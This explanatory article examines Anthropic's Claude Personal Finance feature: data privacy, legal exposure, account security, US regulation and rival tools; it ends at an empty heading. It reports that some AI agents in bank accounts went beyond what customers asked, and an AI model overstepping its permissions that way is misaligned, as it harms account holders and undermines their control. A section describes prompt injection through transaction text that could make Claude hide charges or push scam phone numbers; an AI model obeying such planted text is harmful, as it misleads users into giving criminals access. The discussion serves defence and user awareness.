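A bank record can reveal a lot besides someone's finances. A $40 payment to a clinic every Thursday suggests regular treatment, and a monthly donation to a mosque or church suggests a religion. Train fares and coffee shop purchases show where someone spends the day. If one person starts paying rent that two people used to split, a couple may have separated. These are some of the topics that Anthropic keeps out of Claude's memory by default, and anyone who can read the transactions can guess at them.

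Such guesses can be wrong. The clinic may be treating the account holder's child, and a person can give money to a church they never attend. *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?* (Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire, 2019) tested how well an algorithm could infer personality by comparing two million spending records with the survey answers of 2,193 account holders. The algorithm's predictions of broad personality traits were weak, with a correlation of 0.15 between predicted and actual scores. The correlation for materialism was 0.33, which is better than chance but far too low to judge an individual with confidence. The study didn't measure how well software could spot an illness or a religion, which a single merchant's name can reveal.

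Removing names from financial data offers limited protection. *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) studied three months of credit card records from 1.1 million people, with names and account numbers removed. Knowing the place and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of the people. Someone who knew where a colleague bought lunch on four days could probably find that colleague's other purchases in the data.

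If a user pastes a bank statement into a chat and allows Anthropic to train on it, Anthropic separates the chat from their email address, but the dates and shops in the statement could still identify them. Anthropic's filters may remove some of those details, but keeping the statement out of training is safer.

The records also expose people who never agreed to share anything. If a friend sends the user $75 for dinner every month, the friend's name may appear in the transactions.

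### Can a court demand the chats?

A court can demand chat records. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* let the company disclose personal data to authorities when the law required it, and to other parties in connection with lawsuits. Anthropic's current retention rules allow it to keep chats for legal reasons.

American courts have already dealt with AI chats as evidence. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents a fraud defendant had created with Claude. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted for months. A similar order against Anthropic could suspend the 30-day deletion period.

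The transactions add little to this risk, because a court can already get them from the bank, but the user's questions create a record the bank doesn't have. In a divorce, a bank statement might show that one spouse moved $5,000 to a separate account, and a chat might show that the same spouse first asked Claude how much they could move without the other noticing. The other spouse's lawyer might not need Anthropic's help to get the chat, since courts can order people to hand over their own records.

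### What read-only access prevents

Personal Finance has read-only access to linked accounts, so someone who breaks into a Claude account or tricks Claude can't use the tool to transfer money out.

The information is still useful to a criminal. A caller who knows that someone spent $64.20 at a certain restaurant last night, on a card ending in 4417, can sound like the bank's fraud department. If the victim then reads out a security code, the caller may be able to empty the account through the bank's own app. Some companies also verify customers by asking about recent transactions, and an intruder could answer those questions.

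#### Someone else gets into the Claude account

Linking financial accounts makes a Claude account more valuable to a thief. Users can link bank, card, loan and investment accounts and see their balances and spending on one page, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. An intruder would see that page too, and could ask Claude to summarize it. They might not need the user's bank passwords, because the user has already approved the connections.

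Protecting the Claude login matters about as much as protecting a bank login that can only view accounts. If the user signs in to Claude with a Google account or an emailed link, the email account also needs a strong password and two-step verification. Leaving Claude signed in on a shared family computer gives anyone else who uses the computer access to the account. Anthropic's *Claude* help pages include instructions for reviewing active sessions and logging out of all of them, which is the first thing to do after losing a phone. The user can then unlink the banks to remove Claude's access to the data.

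#### Fake connection pages

People who link an account learn to expect a window that asks them to choose their bank and sign in, and a criminal can build a page that looks the same. Many banks also make customers renew their consent every 12 months, so a user who linked an account a year ago has reason to believe a fake email saying "Your bank connection has expired, sign in to restore it."

Users can ignore the link in such a message and open the hub themselves, where they can renew the connection if it really has expired. A password manager also gives some protection, because it normally won't fill in a bank password on a page with the wrong web address. This helps less at banks without OAuth, where users enter their bank password on Plaid's page even when the request is genuine.

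#### A breach at one of the companies

At least three companies hold some of a linked account's data: the bank, Plaid and Anthropic. Linking the account puts copies in two more places, though it doesn't make the bank any easier to break into.

The damage from a breach would depend on what the attacker took. Stolen chats would reveal whatever the user discussed with Claude. A stolen access token could be worse for privacy because it might expose the whole transaction history, though the thief would also need the app's secret key, which Plaid requires along with the token. Where Plaid still relies on a customer's bank password, the read-only limit would not stop someone who stole that password.

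Criminals have used stolen tokens this way in business software. In August 2025, hackers took tokens from Drift, a chat tool owned by Salesloft, and used them to copy data from hundreds of organizations' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. They didn't need the organizations' passwords. The case did not involve Plaid or bank accounts, but it shows why being able to revoke a token matters. Changing a bank password may not cut off a connection that uses a token, so after a breach the user should also disconnect the app.

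### Hidden instructions in transaction records

Prompt injection means hiding text in data that an AI reads so that the AI follows someone else's instructions. It works because a language model receives the user's question and the data as one stream of text, and can mistake part of the data for a command. Bank records contain text that other people write, such as the name a merchant chooses for card statements and the notes that senders include with some payments.

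*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, tested this kind of attack on AI agents in four simulated environments, including one for online banking. The researchers planted instructions in places such as incoming transactions and bills, then checked whether the agent obeyed. A successful attack could cause a theft because their bank assistant could send money, which Claude can't do in Personal Finance.

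An attack could still distort Claude's answers. Planted text might cause Claude to leave a charge out of a list, or to tell the user to call a phone number about a problem that doesn't exist. The phone call is more dangerous, because the user may trust the advice and give a criminal information or access that Claude could not.

It could also leak data if Claude has a way to send the data out. The software developer Simon Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an AI can read private data, sees text from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. Personal Finance meets the first condition, and transaction records probably meet the second. The third depends on whether Claude can also do things like open web pages or send email through a connector in the same chat. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement whether those tools work alongside linked accounts. Users can reduce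 the risk by turning off any connectors they don't need for questions about money.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported a prompt injection attack on Personal Finance. An attacker would have to get text into the victim's records, and that text would have to get through Plaid, which often cleans up merchants' names. This cleanup makes an attack harder, though it was not designed as a security barrier.

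#### How well the defenses work

AI companies train their models to ignore planted instructions and use other software to look for them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 1% of the time in its web browsing tests, and said this was still a meaningful risk. That figure doesn't apply directly to Personal Finance, because Claude has newer models now and bank records give an attacker much less room to plant instructions than a web page does.

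Defenses can look stronger than they are if they are tested only against known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original tests of many of them had found success rates near zero.

A more reliable approach limits what the AI can do after it has read untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes a system called CaMeL, which plans its actions from the user's request alone, so outside data can't change the plan. It completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with guaranteed protection against certain attacks, compared with 84% for a system with no defense.

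Read-only access follows the same principle and stays in place even if an attack fools Claude completely. But it doesn't make Claude's answers trustworthy, so a user should never call a phone number or follow a link that Claude found in a transaction; the number on the back of the card is safer.

### Bank of America's warning about passwords

Nine days before Anthropic's launch, news broke that Bank of America had emailed customers asking them not to share usernames or passwords with outside services, including AI agents that offer to act for them. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes the email as saying that customers who do so anyway are "responsible for activity resulting from that access." The article also notes that the warning does not override federal protections against transfers that are genuinely unauthorized.

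CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported, citing an investigation by Axios, that major US banks had found unvetted AI agents inside customers' accounts, often because the customers had handed over a username and password. Some of the agents went beyond what the customers had asked for, and the banks struggled to tell those agents from ones following instructions. Morgan Stanley reportedly began blocking agents. JPMorgan Chase and Citi also restricted access.

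An agent with a customer's password can do almost anything the customer can do online. The bank may also mistake the agent for a thief and lock the account (Sizov, *Bank of America*, 2026).

Linking through Plaid avoids most of this for Bank of America customers, because they sign in through OAuth and the bank knows which company is asking for data. Keverenge describes bank-authorized, read-only connections as a middle ground. The warning is harder to heed at a smaller bank without OAuth, because Plaid is itself an outside service.

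The read-only limit applies only to Personal Finance. Anthropic sells other tools that let Claude click and type in a user's browser or on their computer. If the user is signed in to their bank there, Claude may be able to reach the buttons that move money. Someone who chose Personal Finance because it can't make payments should not give those tools access to their bank's website.

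## Is this financial advice, and which US rules apply?

Anthropic says Personal Finance "isn't designed to give investment advice," which describes the company's intention. Whether US law treats a business as an investment adviser depends on what the business does for its customers, so the legal answer can change with what a user asks.

### What makes a business an investment adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies to anyone who, as a business and for compensation, advises other people on the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Securities include stocks, bonds and shares in investment funds. The Act also covers people who regularly publish analyses of securities for pay, according to the official text on GovInfo.

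US rules for investment advisers can apply to advice given by software. Betterment and Wealthfront, which use software to manage customers' investments, are registered as advisers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. A company whose newer AI tool gives investment advice might also have to register, according to *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise.

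Personal Finance probably meets the compensation test, because only paying subscribers can use it. SEC staff have long counted any economic benefit as compensation, even if the customer pays no separate fee for the advice. Anthropic could argue that offering a general AI assistant does not put it in the business of advising on securities. But the main issue is whether Claude's answers amount to advice about securities.

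In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register as an investment adviser, because every reader got the same general advice. Anthropic would find this exception for publishers harder to use for answers based on one person's accounts.

A registered adviser owes clients a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires the adviser to find out the client's goals, finances and tolerance for risk, and to give advice that suits them. The duty of loyalty forbids the adviser from putting their interests ahead of the client's and requires them to disclose conflicts, such as a commission on a recommended fund.

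Budgeting help falls outside the Act because it doesn't concern securities, but the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 probably covers it. That law bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance, and its list of financial services includes advice on individuals' finances and help with managing debt. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the ban, but users may not be able to count on enforcement. By May 2025, President Trump and Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, had both called for eliminating the agency, according to American Banker's *The CFPB plans to kill the 1033 rule. Open banking lives on*.

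### Three questions a user might ask

Answering "Where did my money go?" is safely outside the Advisers Act because Claude adds up past spending and recommends nothing. Even if one transaction is a $200 transfer to a brokerage, reporting it is not advice about what to buy.

A user who asks "Should I pay off my card or save?" wants a recommendation, but usually not one about securities. Suppose the user has $1,000 to spare, a card that charges 22.5% a year and a savings account that pays 4%. Paying down the card saves about $225 in interest over a year, while the savings account earns $40. Claude can make that comparison without mentioning a security. If Claude suggests putting the $1,000 in a stock fund instead, it comes much closer to giving investment advice, even if it doesn't name a fund.

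A user might ask Claude, "Should I sell my index fund?" An index fund is a security that tracks a list of stocks or bonds. Claude could explain how selling a fund works, or how the tax rules apply, without telling the user what to do, but answering "Yes, sell it" would be a personal recommendation.

Claude also lacks the information to make that recommendation well, because it sees only the investment account's balance. If the user bought the fund for $10,000 and it is now worth $16,000, selling it in a taxable account would produce a $6,000 gain and, at a 15% tax rate, $900 in federal tax. The linked data would not show the purchase price, and a human adviser who recommended a sale without asking for that price could breach the duty of care.

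### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

A disclaimer can help users know what to expect and support a company's claim that it did not present itself as an adviser. But if the company gives investment advice, a disclaimer doesn't change that. The Advisers Act also voids any contract term in which a client waives the Act's protections. Anthropic's statement about the feature's design would be a weak defense if Claude regularly told subscribers which funds to sell, and a much more convincing one if Claude reliably explained the considerations and left the decision to them.

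Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) go further than its launch announcement. They forbid users to rely on Claude to buy or sell securities, or to get advice about securities or "other financial products or services." Credit cards and savings accounts are financial products, so the terms, read literally, could cover the question about paying off a card. That fits poorly with Anthropic's promotion of the feature for questions such as how much someone could save each month.

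The terms took effect in October 2025, more than a year before the launch. They allow Anthropic to add terms for a particular feature, which take priority if they conflict with the general terms. Any terms that appear when subscribers open Personal Finance are therefore worth reading.

OpenAI has a softer disclaimer for ChatGPT's account-linking feature. The company says ChatGPT is not a fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to put a client's interests first) or a registered adviser, but describes its answers as useful for information and planning.

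### What regulators and lawyers have said

Regulators have been clearer about firms that already hold a license than about AI companies. An adviser who passes on a chatbot's stock pick is responsible for it, and Debevoise notes that existing duties apply in full when a firm uses AI. Those duties protect a registered firm's clients, but they don't settle whether the company that made the chatbot must register.

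In a February 2026 speech, Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees investment advisers and funds, discussed AI tools that could help investors with fund information. One of the regulatory questions he raised, according to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*, was "Would it require registration as an investment adviser?" Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reported that Daly also said worries about liability were slowing the industry's use of AI but could be overcome.

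In June, seven Democratic members of Congress asked the SEC when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether developers would have to act in users' best interests. Their letter, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), was about AI agents that trade stocks through brokerage accounts. Personal Finance can't trade, so it raises fewer of their concerns, but whether a developer must register doesn't depend on who places the order. The members asked for answers by July 31, and the SEC does not appear to have published a reply.

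Some critics think the main problem is the lack of personal liability. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, argues that a duty to put clients first has "no teeth" if the adviser can't suffer for breaking it, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*. Chatbot users don't have the specific duties owed to them that an adviser's client can enforce. But the companies behind chatbots still have to obey consumer protection law, so the article's claim that chatbots legally owe their users nothing is too strong if applied to those companies.

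### Who has to protect the data?

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the main federal law on how financial companies handle customers' information. Its privacy rules require them to explain what they share and to let customers refuse some sharing with unrelated companies. A bank can still send data to Plaid when the customer asks it to.

The safeguards rules cover security, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the version for most financial companies that aren't banks. These companies must have a written security program, put a qualified person in charge of it, encrypt customer data and use multi-factor authentication. If someone gets hold of unencrypted data on 500 or more customers, the company must notify the FTC within 30 days.

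These rules apply to "financial institutions," a term that covers many companies besides banks, including those whose business is processing or transmitting financial data. A data aggregator such as Plaid therefore very likely qualifies.

Anthropic's position is less certain. The definition also includes financial advisory services, and a feature that studies a person's accounts and answers questions about them looks a lot like such a service. But the FTC's rule covers only companies that are "significantly engaged" in financial activities. Anthropic could argue that Personal Finance is a small part of a general AI business, though that argument would weaken if millions of subscribers linked their accounts.

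Part of the Act may apply to Anthropic even if it is not a financial institution. Companies that receive customer data from a financial institution face limits on passing it to others. These limits are narrower than a duty to run a full security program, and it's unclear how they apply to an AI company's internal use of the data. Foster and Sherman also asked the SEC whether any rules govern how AI developers sell or use investors' information.

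Anthropic's promises about training and memory matter more while the law is unclear. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, whether or not that company is a financial institution. Individuals cannot sue under Gramm-Leach-Bliley.

### The right to share bank data

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act governs how companies protect customer data. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires banks to give customers their account data on request, under rules written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* explains. The bureau finalized its rule in October 2024.

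The rule required banks and card issuers to share customers' data free of charge with the customers and with companies the customers authorized. The data included balances, upcoming bills, account terms such as interest rates, and 24 months of transactions. Banks had to provide a dedicated connection for other companies' software, so that aggregators would no longer need customers' passwords.

Companies receiving the data could collect only what they reasonably needed for the service the customer had requested. They could not sell the data or use it for targeted advertising, and they had to renew the customer's permission every year. They also had to meet the Gramm-Leach-Bliley security standards even if that law did not otherwise apply to them, which would have largely settled the security question for Anthropic.

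The rule could also have improved Claude's answers. It would have required banks to make card rates and upcoming bills available, though Anthropic would still have needed to request them. Claude gets neither now. The rule did not cover mortgages or auto loans.

#### The lawsuit and the rewrite

Forcht Bank, the Kentucky Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute (a trade group for large banks) sued the CFPB in Kentucky as soon as it finished the rule. They argued that Congress had not authorized the bureau to make banks share data with outside companies for free.

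Much of the case depends on who counts as a consumer's "representative." The law gives data rights to consumers and their "agents, trustees, or representatives," as Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) notes. Under the 2024 rule, an app that a customer had authorized counted as a representative. Under a narrower reading, a representative must have a fiduciary duty to the customer. Anthropic and OpenAI do not claim to be fiduciaries, so that reading could leave their users with no legal right to make a bank share data with either company. Banks could still choose to share it.

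After the Trump administration took over, the CFPB stopped defending its own rule and told the court in May 2025 that the rule was unlawful. That summer it decided to rewrite the rule instead. It began the rewrite in August with a notice, *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration*, in which it sought comments on who counts as a representative, whether banks can charge fees, and how to handle security and privacy.

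On October 29, 2025, Judge Danny Reeves found that the banks would probably win, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*. Reeves barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule during the rewrite, so the first deadline, April 1, 2026, passed without effect. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes the rule as existing "on paper, but not in practice."

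The bureau first planned to issue an interim rule, which would have taken effect faster and with less public comment. By August 2026 it had instead sent a new proposal to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). This review is usually one of the last steps before an agency publishes a proposal for comment, and it appears to be the latest public step as of early December.

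A new rule may not end the dispute. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the rule's fee provisions. States could also act on their own. *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) reports that New York lawmakers introduced two matching bills in March that would require banks to offer connections for data requests, and that both were still in committee in June.

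Account linking depends mostly on contracts between banks and aggregators. Large banks have kept signing these contracts, partly because they want to end password sharing, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026). The stalled rule is therefore unlikely to cut Claude off from a major bank suddenly, but it leaves users with little legal leverage if a bank refuses to connect.

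#### Who pays for the connection?

In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase told aggregators that it planned to charge them for customer data. Forbes reported that the proposed prices would cost Plaid about $300 million a year, roughly three-quarters of its 2024 revenue. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Seeks Comments on Bank Fees as Consumer-Data Rule Reworked* (2025) noted that the CFPB asked about fees in its August notice, after JPMorgan's proposal.

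JPMorgan and Plaid settled their own dispute that September by extending their data agreement. Plaid agreed to pay an undisclosed price. By November, JPMorgan had deals with aggregators responsible for more than 95% of the data requests it receives, CNBC reported.

Banks argue that they pay to build and secure these connections while other companies profit from them. JPMorgan also objected to the number of data requests. According to an internal memo that CNBC obtained, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, and customers had started only 13% of them. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) supported reopening the rule, saying in a press release that many parts of the 2024 version went far beyond what the law required and could create security risks.

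Aggregators and the apps they serve reply that the data belongs to the customer, who already has a relationship with the bank. A bank could also use high fees to weaken companies that compete with it. The research group FinRegLab (2025) told the CFPB that customers' ability to direct their data elsewhere is vital to innovation and competition, though it did not dismiss the bureau's review.

Both sides have a point. A bank with millions of customers can charge a price that has little to do with its costs, especially if an app cannot do without those customers. But the Consumer Federation of America (2025), a consumer group, shared the banks' complaint about excessive requests. It said aggregators had often requested data much more frequently than consumers would expect, and it blamed the lack of common standards.

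The CFPB was considering a compromise that would let banks charge for data requests only after answering a certain number for free, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*, which cited a June analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr.

The size of that allowance could affect Personal Finance. Plaid's usual one to four checks a day come to about 30 to 120 a month, even if the user rarely opens the hub. If the allowance were 30 requests a month, a daily check would be free, but four checks a day would leave about 90 a month to pay for. Plaid could absorb that cost or pass it on to Anthropic. Or it could check less often, which would make balances less current.

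### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents about privacy policies, safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

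The FTC is using its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. A subpoena is a demand for information and doesn't mean a company has broken the law. The subpoenas came before Anthropic launched Personal Finance, and no public report appears to connect the inquiry to the feature. The inquiry could still affect subscribers if it led Anthropic to change its privacy practices across Claude.

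### What can a user do after a wrong answer?

Suppose Claude overlooks a bill and tells a user they can afford a $400 purchase. The bill then overdraws the account, and the bank charges a $35 fee. The user's best chance of getting the $35 back is probably to ask the bank, because Anthropic accepts very little responsibility for Claude's mistakes.

Under Anthropic's consumer terms, people use Claude at their own risk and should not rely on an answer without checking it. Anthropic denies liability for any damages as far as the law allows. If it is liable anyway, the terms cap its total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous six months. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap would be $120, which would cover the overdraft fee but only a fraction of the $900 tax bill from selling the index fund.

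If a user sold the fund because of Claude's answer, Anthropic could also argue that the user broke the contract, since the terms forbid relying on Claude for that decision. Users agree to cover certain costs that Anthropic incurs because they broke the terms.

The terms acknowledge that some places do not allow all of these limits. California law, which governs the contract, does not let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or deliberate harm, but an honest mistake in a spending total is not fraud or deliberate harm. If Claude gave investment advice in breach of the Advisers Act, the terms could not waive the Act's protections, but the user would first have to show that the Act applied.

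The terms contain no arbitration clause, so a user can sue Anthropic, but only in San Francisco. California's small claims courts hear individuals' claims of up to $12,500 without lawyers. The liability cap would still make many claims not worth pursuing.

If a bank or merchant makes a mistake, Claude's answer doesn't reduce the user's rights against them. For example, if a restaurant charges a card twice and Claude misses it, the user can still dispute the second charge with the card issuer. Federal law generally gives the user 60 days from the date the issuer sends the first statement showing the error, and that deadline stays the same even if Claude said everything looked fine.

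## How does it compare with rival tools, and why do AI companies want this business?

ChatGPT's finance feature, which also uses Plaid, is the closest rival to Personal Finance. OpenAI released it to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US on May 15, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Plaid to Connect Bank Accounts*, and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on June 25.

| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
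| Launch | November 5, 2026 | May 15, 2026 |
| Eligible US plans | Pro, Max and Ultra | Pro at launch, Plus since June 25 |
| Can it move money? | No | No |
| Investments | Account balance only | Investments and their performance |
| Debts | Balances, without interest rates or loan terms | Liabilities data |
| Memory | Designed not to save anything from chats that use linked accounts | Keeps "financial memories," which the user can delete |
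| Model training | No, for chats in the hub | Depends on the user's general setting |
| After the user disconnects | Claude can no longer see the account's data | OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days |
| Possible additions | Work with licensed professionals and regulated firms | Actions through Intuit, a financial software company |

### Where ChatGPT has more to work with

Quartz (2026) reported that ChatGPT users can connect accounts at more than 12,000 institutions, including investment firms such as Schwab, Fidelity and Robinhood. A dashboard then shows their investment performance, spending, subscriptions and upcoming bills. The 12,000 figure probably describes Plaid's network, so Claude should be able to reach many of the same institutions. The two assistants differ more in what data they get from those institutions.

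Investment data matters most for long-range plans. For example, people can ask ChatGPT how to buy a house within five years, according to The AI Track's *ChatGPT Launches Personal Finance Tools for Pro Users*. Suppose a user has $60,000 for the down payment in a brokerage account. If the money is in stock funds, a 20% fall shortly before the purchase would leave $48,000. If it is in a money market fund, which holds very short-term debt, its value would hardly change. ChatGPT can check which kind of fund the user owns, but Claude sees only the account balance, so the user has to tell it.

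ChatGPT may also have an advantage with debt. Plaid sells a product called Liabilities that supplies interest rates and payment due dates for many credit cards, student loans and mortgages. If OpenAI uses it, ChatGPT can tell a user which of two cards has the higher interest rate without asking for the rates. PYMNTS noted that Anthropic's tool launched with fewer investment and credit features than ChatGPT.

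Having more data doesn't guarantee better answers, and no published test appears to compare how accurately the two assistants handle a user's accounts.

### Where Claude's rules are stricter

ChatGPT's financial memories hold facts a bank record can't show, such as a planned purchase, a savings goal or a loan from a relative. A user who tells ChatGPT that they owe their sister $3,000 doesn't have to repeat it the next time they ask for a budget, but in Claude they probably would have to. The drawback is that ChatGPT keeps a lasting list of private facts about the user's money.

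Users can view and delete these memories on ChatGPT's Finances page, iAfrica reported. The 30-day deletion period applies to data that OpenAI synced from an account, while the memory about the sister came from the user. Anyone who wants to leave the feature completely would therefore need to disconnect the accounts and delete the memories and any old chats that mention them.

OpenAI can train on financial conversations if the user's general training setting allows it, according to Thurrott. This protects anyone who has already turned training off, though it may not protect users who never checked the setting. Anthropic's training rule for the hub doesn't depend on a setting. For people who manage their settings carefully, the two companies' rules have fairly similar effects.

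ChatGPT also has temporary chats, but these can't use data from linked accounts, so a user can't use one to ask about last month's spending.

A homeowner with a retirement account and several loans will probably get more from ChatGPT. Someone who only wants to know where their paycheck goes has little use for ChatGPT's extra data, and Claude's stricter defaults are a reason to prefer Claude.

### Google, Perplexity and Instinct

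Google's AI assistant, Gemini, can analyze spending through Google Wallet, Keverenge reported. Wallet is the app that many Android users pay with in stores. An assistant that relies on it would be good at tracking coffee and groceries bought with a phone, but could easily miss rent paid from a checking account by bank transfer. Google has the advantage that many people already have the app.

Perplexity, which began as an AI search engine, added Plaid connections before OpenAI did. It later extended them to checking, savings, credit card and loan accounts in a tool called Computer, according to Emarketer's *Perplexity expands sources of personal financial data for AI analysis*. Computer divides a task into steps and gives each one to an AI agent that uses a suitable model. This could help with a long job, such as comparing a user's loans with current offers and writing up the results, but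 it has no obvious benefit for a simple one, such as adding up a grocery bill.

The startup Instinct makes a personal agent, an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. An agent with permission to make payments could pay a bill that Claude can only point out. It could also pay the wrong bill, a risk Anthropic avoids by keeping Personal Finance read-only.

### Connectors that reached Claude first

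Before November, Claude users could already ask about their own accounts by adding a connector. Era announced on May 8 that it had become the first personal finance connector in Anthropic's directory, according to a press release published by Financial IT, *Era Becomes the First Personal Finance Connector in Anthropic's Claude Directory* (2026). Intuit, the budgeting app PocketSmith and some banks also offer connectors.

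A connector can do things that Personal Finance can't. Era advertises "automated actions" that make real changes to a user's accounts, and it links foreign banks. PocketSmith's customers can ask about records they have already sorted into their own categories, so they may not have to correct Claude's categories. A bank's own connector doesn't send the data through an aggregator, but it covers only that bank.

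The protections also differ. A chat that uses Era's connector outside the hub follows the user's ordinary privacy settings. Era also has its own data rules and may have its own products to sell. Before adding a connector, a user should check whether it can only read accounts or can also change them.

Anthropic now competes with companies it invited into Claude. Someone who pays for Claude and wants a monthly spending total no longer needs Era. Era can still attract people who want automated actions or who bank outside the United States, but it could lose that advantage if Anthropic adds those features. Anthropic also earns money from rival apps that build on its models, such as Rocket Money, so it has some reason not to drive them all away.

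### How many people use AI for this?

OpenAI says more than 200 million people ask ChatGPT about finance every month. That number includes anyone who wants a mortgage term explained, so it is weak evidence of how many people would let an AI read their bank records.

PYMNTS's research arm, PYMNTS Intelligence, put Claude's share of consumers using AI for money management at 4%, up from 3%, compared with 15% for ChatGPT. PYMNTS published these figures the day after Anthropic launched Personal Finance, so they predate any effect it could have had and are best treated as a baseline for later surveys.

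ChatGPT's lead over Claude is wider in general use than in money management. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. By that forecast, ChatGPT would have nearly seven times as many US users as Claude, while its lead in PYMNTS's money management figures is less than four to one. The difference only weakly suggests that Claude's users are unusually willing to discuss money with it, because the two sources measured different things.

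Plaid found that nearly two-thirds of US users who linked accounts to AI assistants had never used a finance app that runs on Plaid. If that is right, AI assistants are reaching many people whom those apps did not. But some of these people may have used their bank's own budgeting page, a spreadsheet or an app that relies on another aggregator. Plaid also has an interest in showing that AI brings in new customers.

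### What the companies stand to gain

OpenAI's public explanation is convenience. Its product lead, Ty Geri, said people struggle to understand their finances because the information is "spread across different apps, accounts and spreadsheets," CFOtech US reported. Many households have this problem, and a company that solves it can also charge them for the service.

OpenAI acquired the team behind Hiro Finance in April, a month before its own launch, and had earlier bought Roi, another personal finance startup. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also released health tools, as iAfrica noted. In both health and finance, the companies are building separate products to answer sensitive questions that people already bring to a general chatbot.

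#### Subscriptions

The simplest motive is to sell subscriptions, since Personal Finance isn't on the Free plan.

Subscriptions are a small part of Anthropic's business, though. They brought in $3.22 billion in the first half of 2026, about 20% of its revenue, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's prospectus. Most of the rest came from businesses that pay based on their usage. The 20% includes the Team and Enterprise plans, so individuals account for less than that, but Anthropic does not report their share separately.

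If Personal Finance attracted a million new subscribers at $20 a month, Anthropic would take in an extra $240 million a year. That would add less than 1% to its revenue, which was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or $32.6 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic would also have to pay for the computing and for Plaid's service.

Sacra calculated that about 40 million small customers together supplied 26% of Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September, while some 11,900 large customers supplied the other 74%. That is roughly $230 a year for each small customer. The 40 million include small businesses as well as individuals, so the figure isn't a count of people who could use Personal Finance.

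#### Daily use

Most Claude subscribers pay a fixed price, so someone who asks about their spending every morning usually pays no more than someone who asks once a month, despite costing more to serve. Anthropic benefits from frequent use if it keeps people from canceling. Personal finance gives people a reason to stay subscribed because bills and paychecks keep arriving, whereas someone who subscribed for help with a wedding speech may cancel after the wedding.

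Subscribers who cancel lose access to Personal Finance, but that is a fairly weak reason to stay, because their transactions remain at the bank and they can link the same accounts to ChatGPT in a few minutes. ChatGPT's financial memories are harder to replace, since a user who has spent months explaining their goals and family loans would have to start again elsewhere. Anthropic's decision not to save such details protects privacy and makes it easier for customers to leave.

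Personal use may also lead to business sales. The Chinese analysis reports that Anthropic counts the computing cost of free access as a sales and marketing expense, and offers it largely to build awareness and habits. Developers who like Claude may persuade their employers to buy it. Someone who plans a household budget with Claude could do the same, though budgeting leads to business sales less directly than writing software does.

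In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its individual subscribers as "prosumers," people such as researchers, developers and writers who pay for AI to do knowledge work. Almost every adult has bills, so a budgeting tool could appeal to a much wider group.

#### Commissions

The third source of income is commissions on financial products, which many budgeting apps already collect. Anthropic has ruled out sponsored recommendations in Personal Finance. OpenAI's plans are less clear, because its partnership with Intuit could lead to commissions on products offered through ChatGPT. Intuit owns Credit Karma, which earns money when users take out the credit cards and loans it shows them. ChatGPT users might use Intuit just to estimate a tax bill, but they could also use it to apply for a card.

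### Did the stock market listing play a part?

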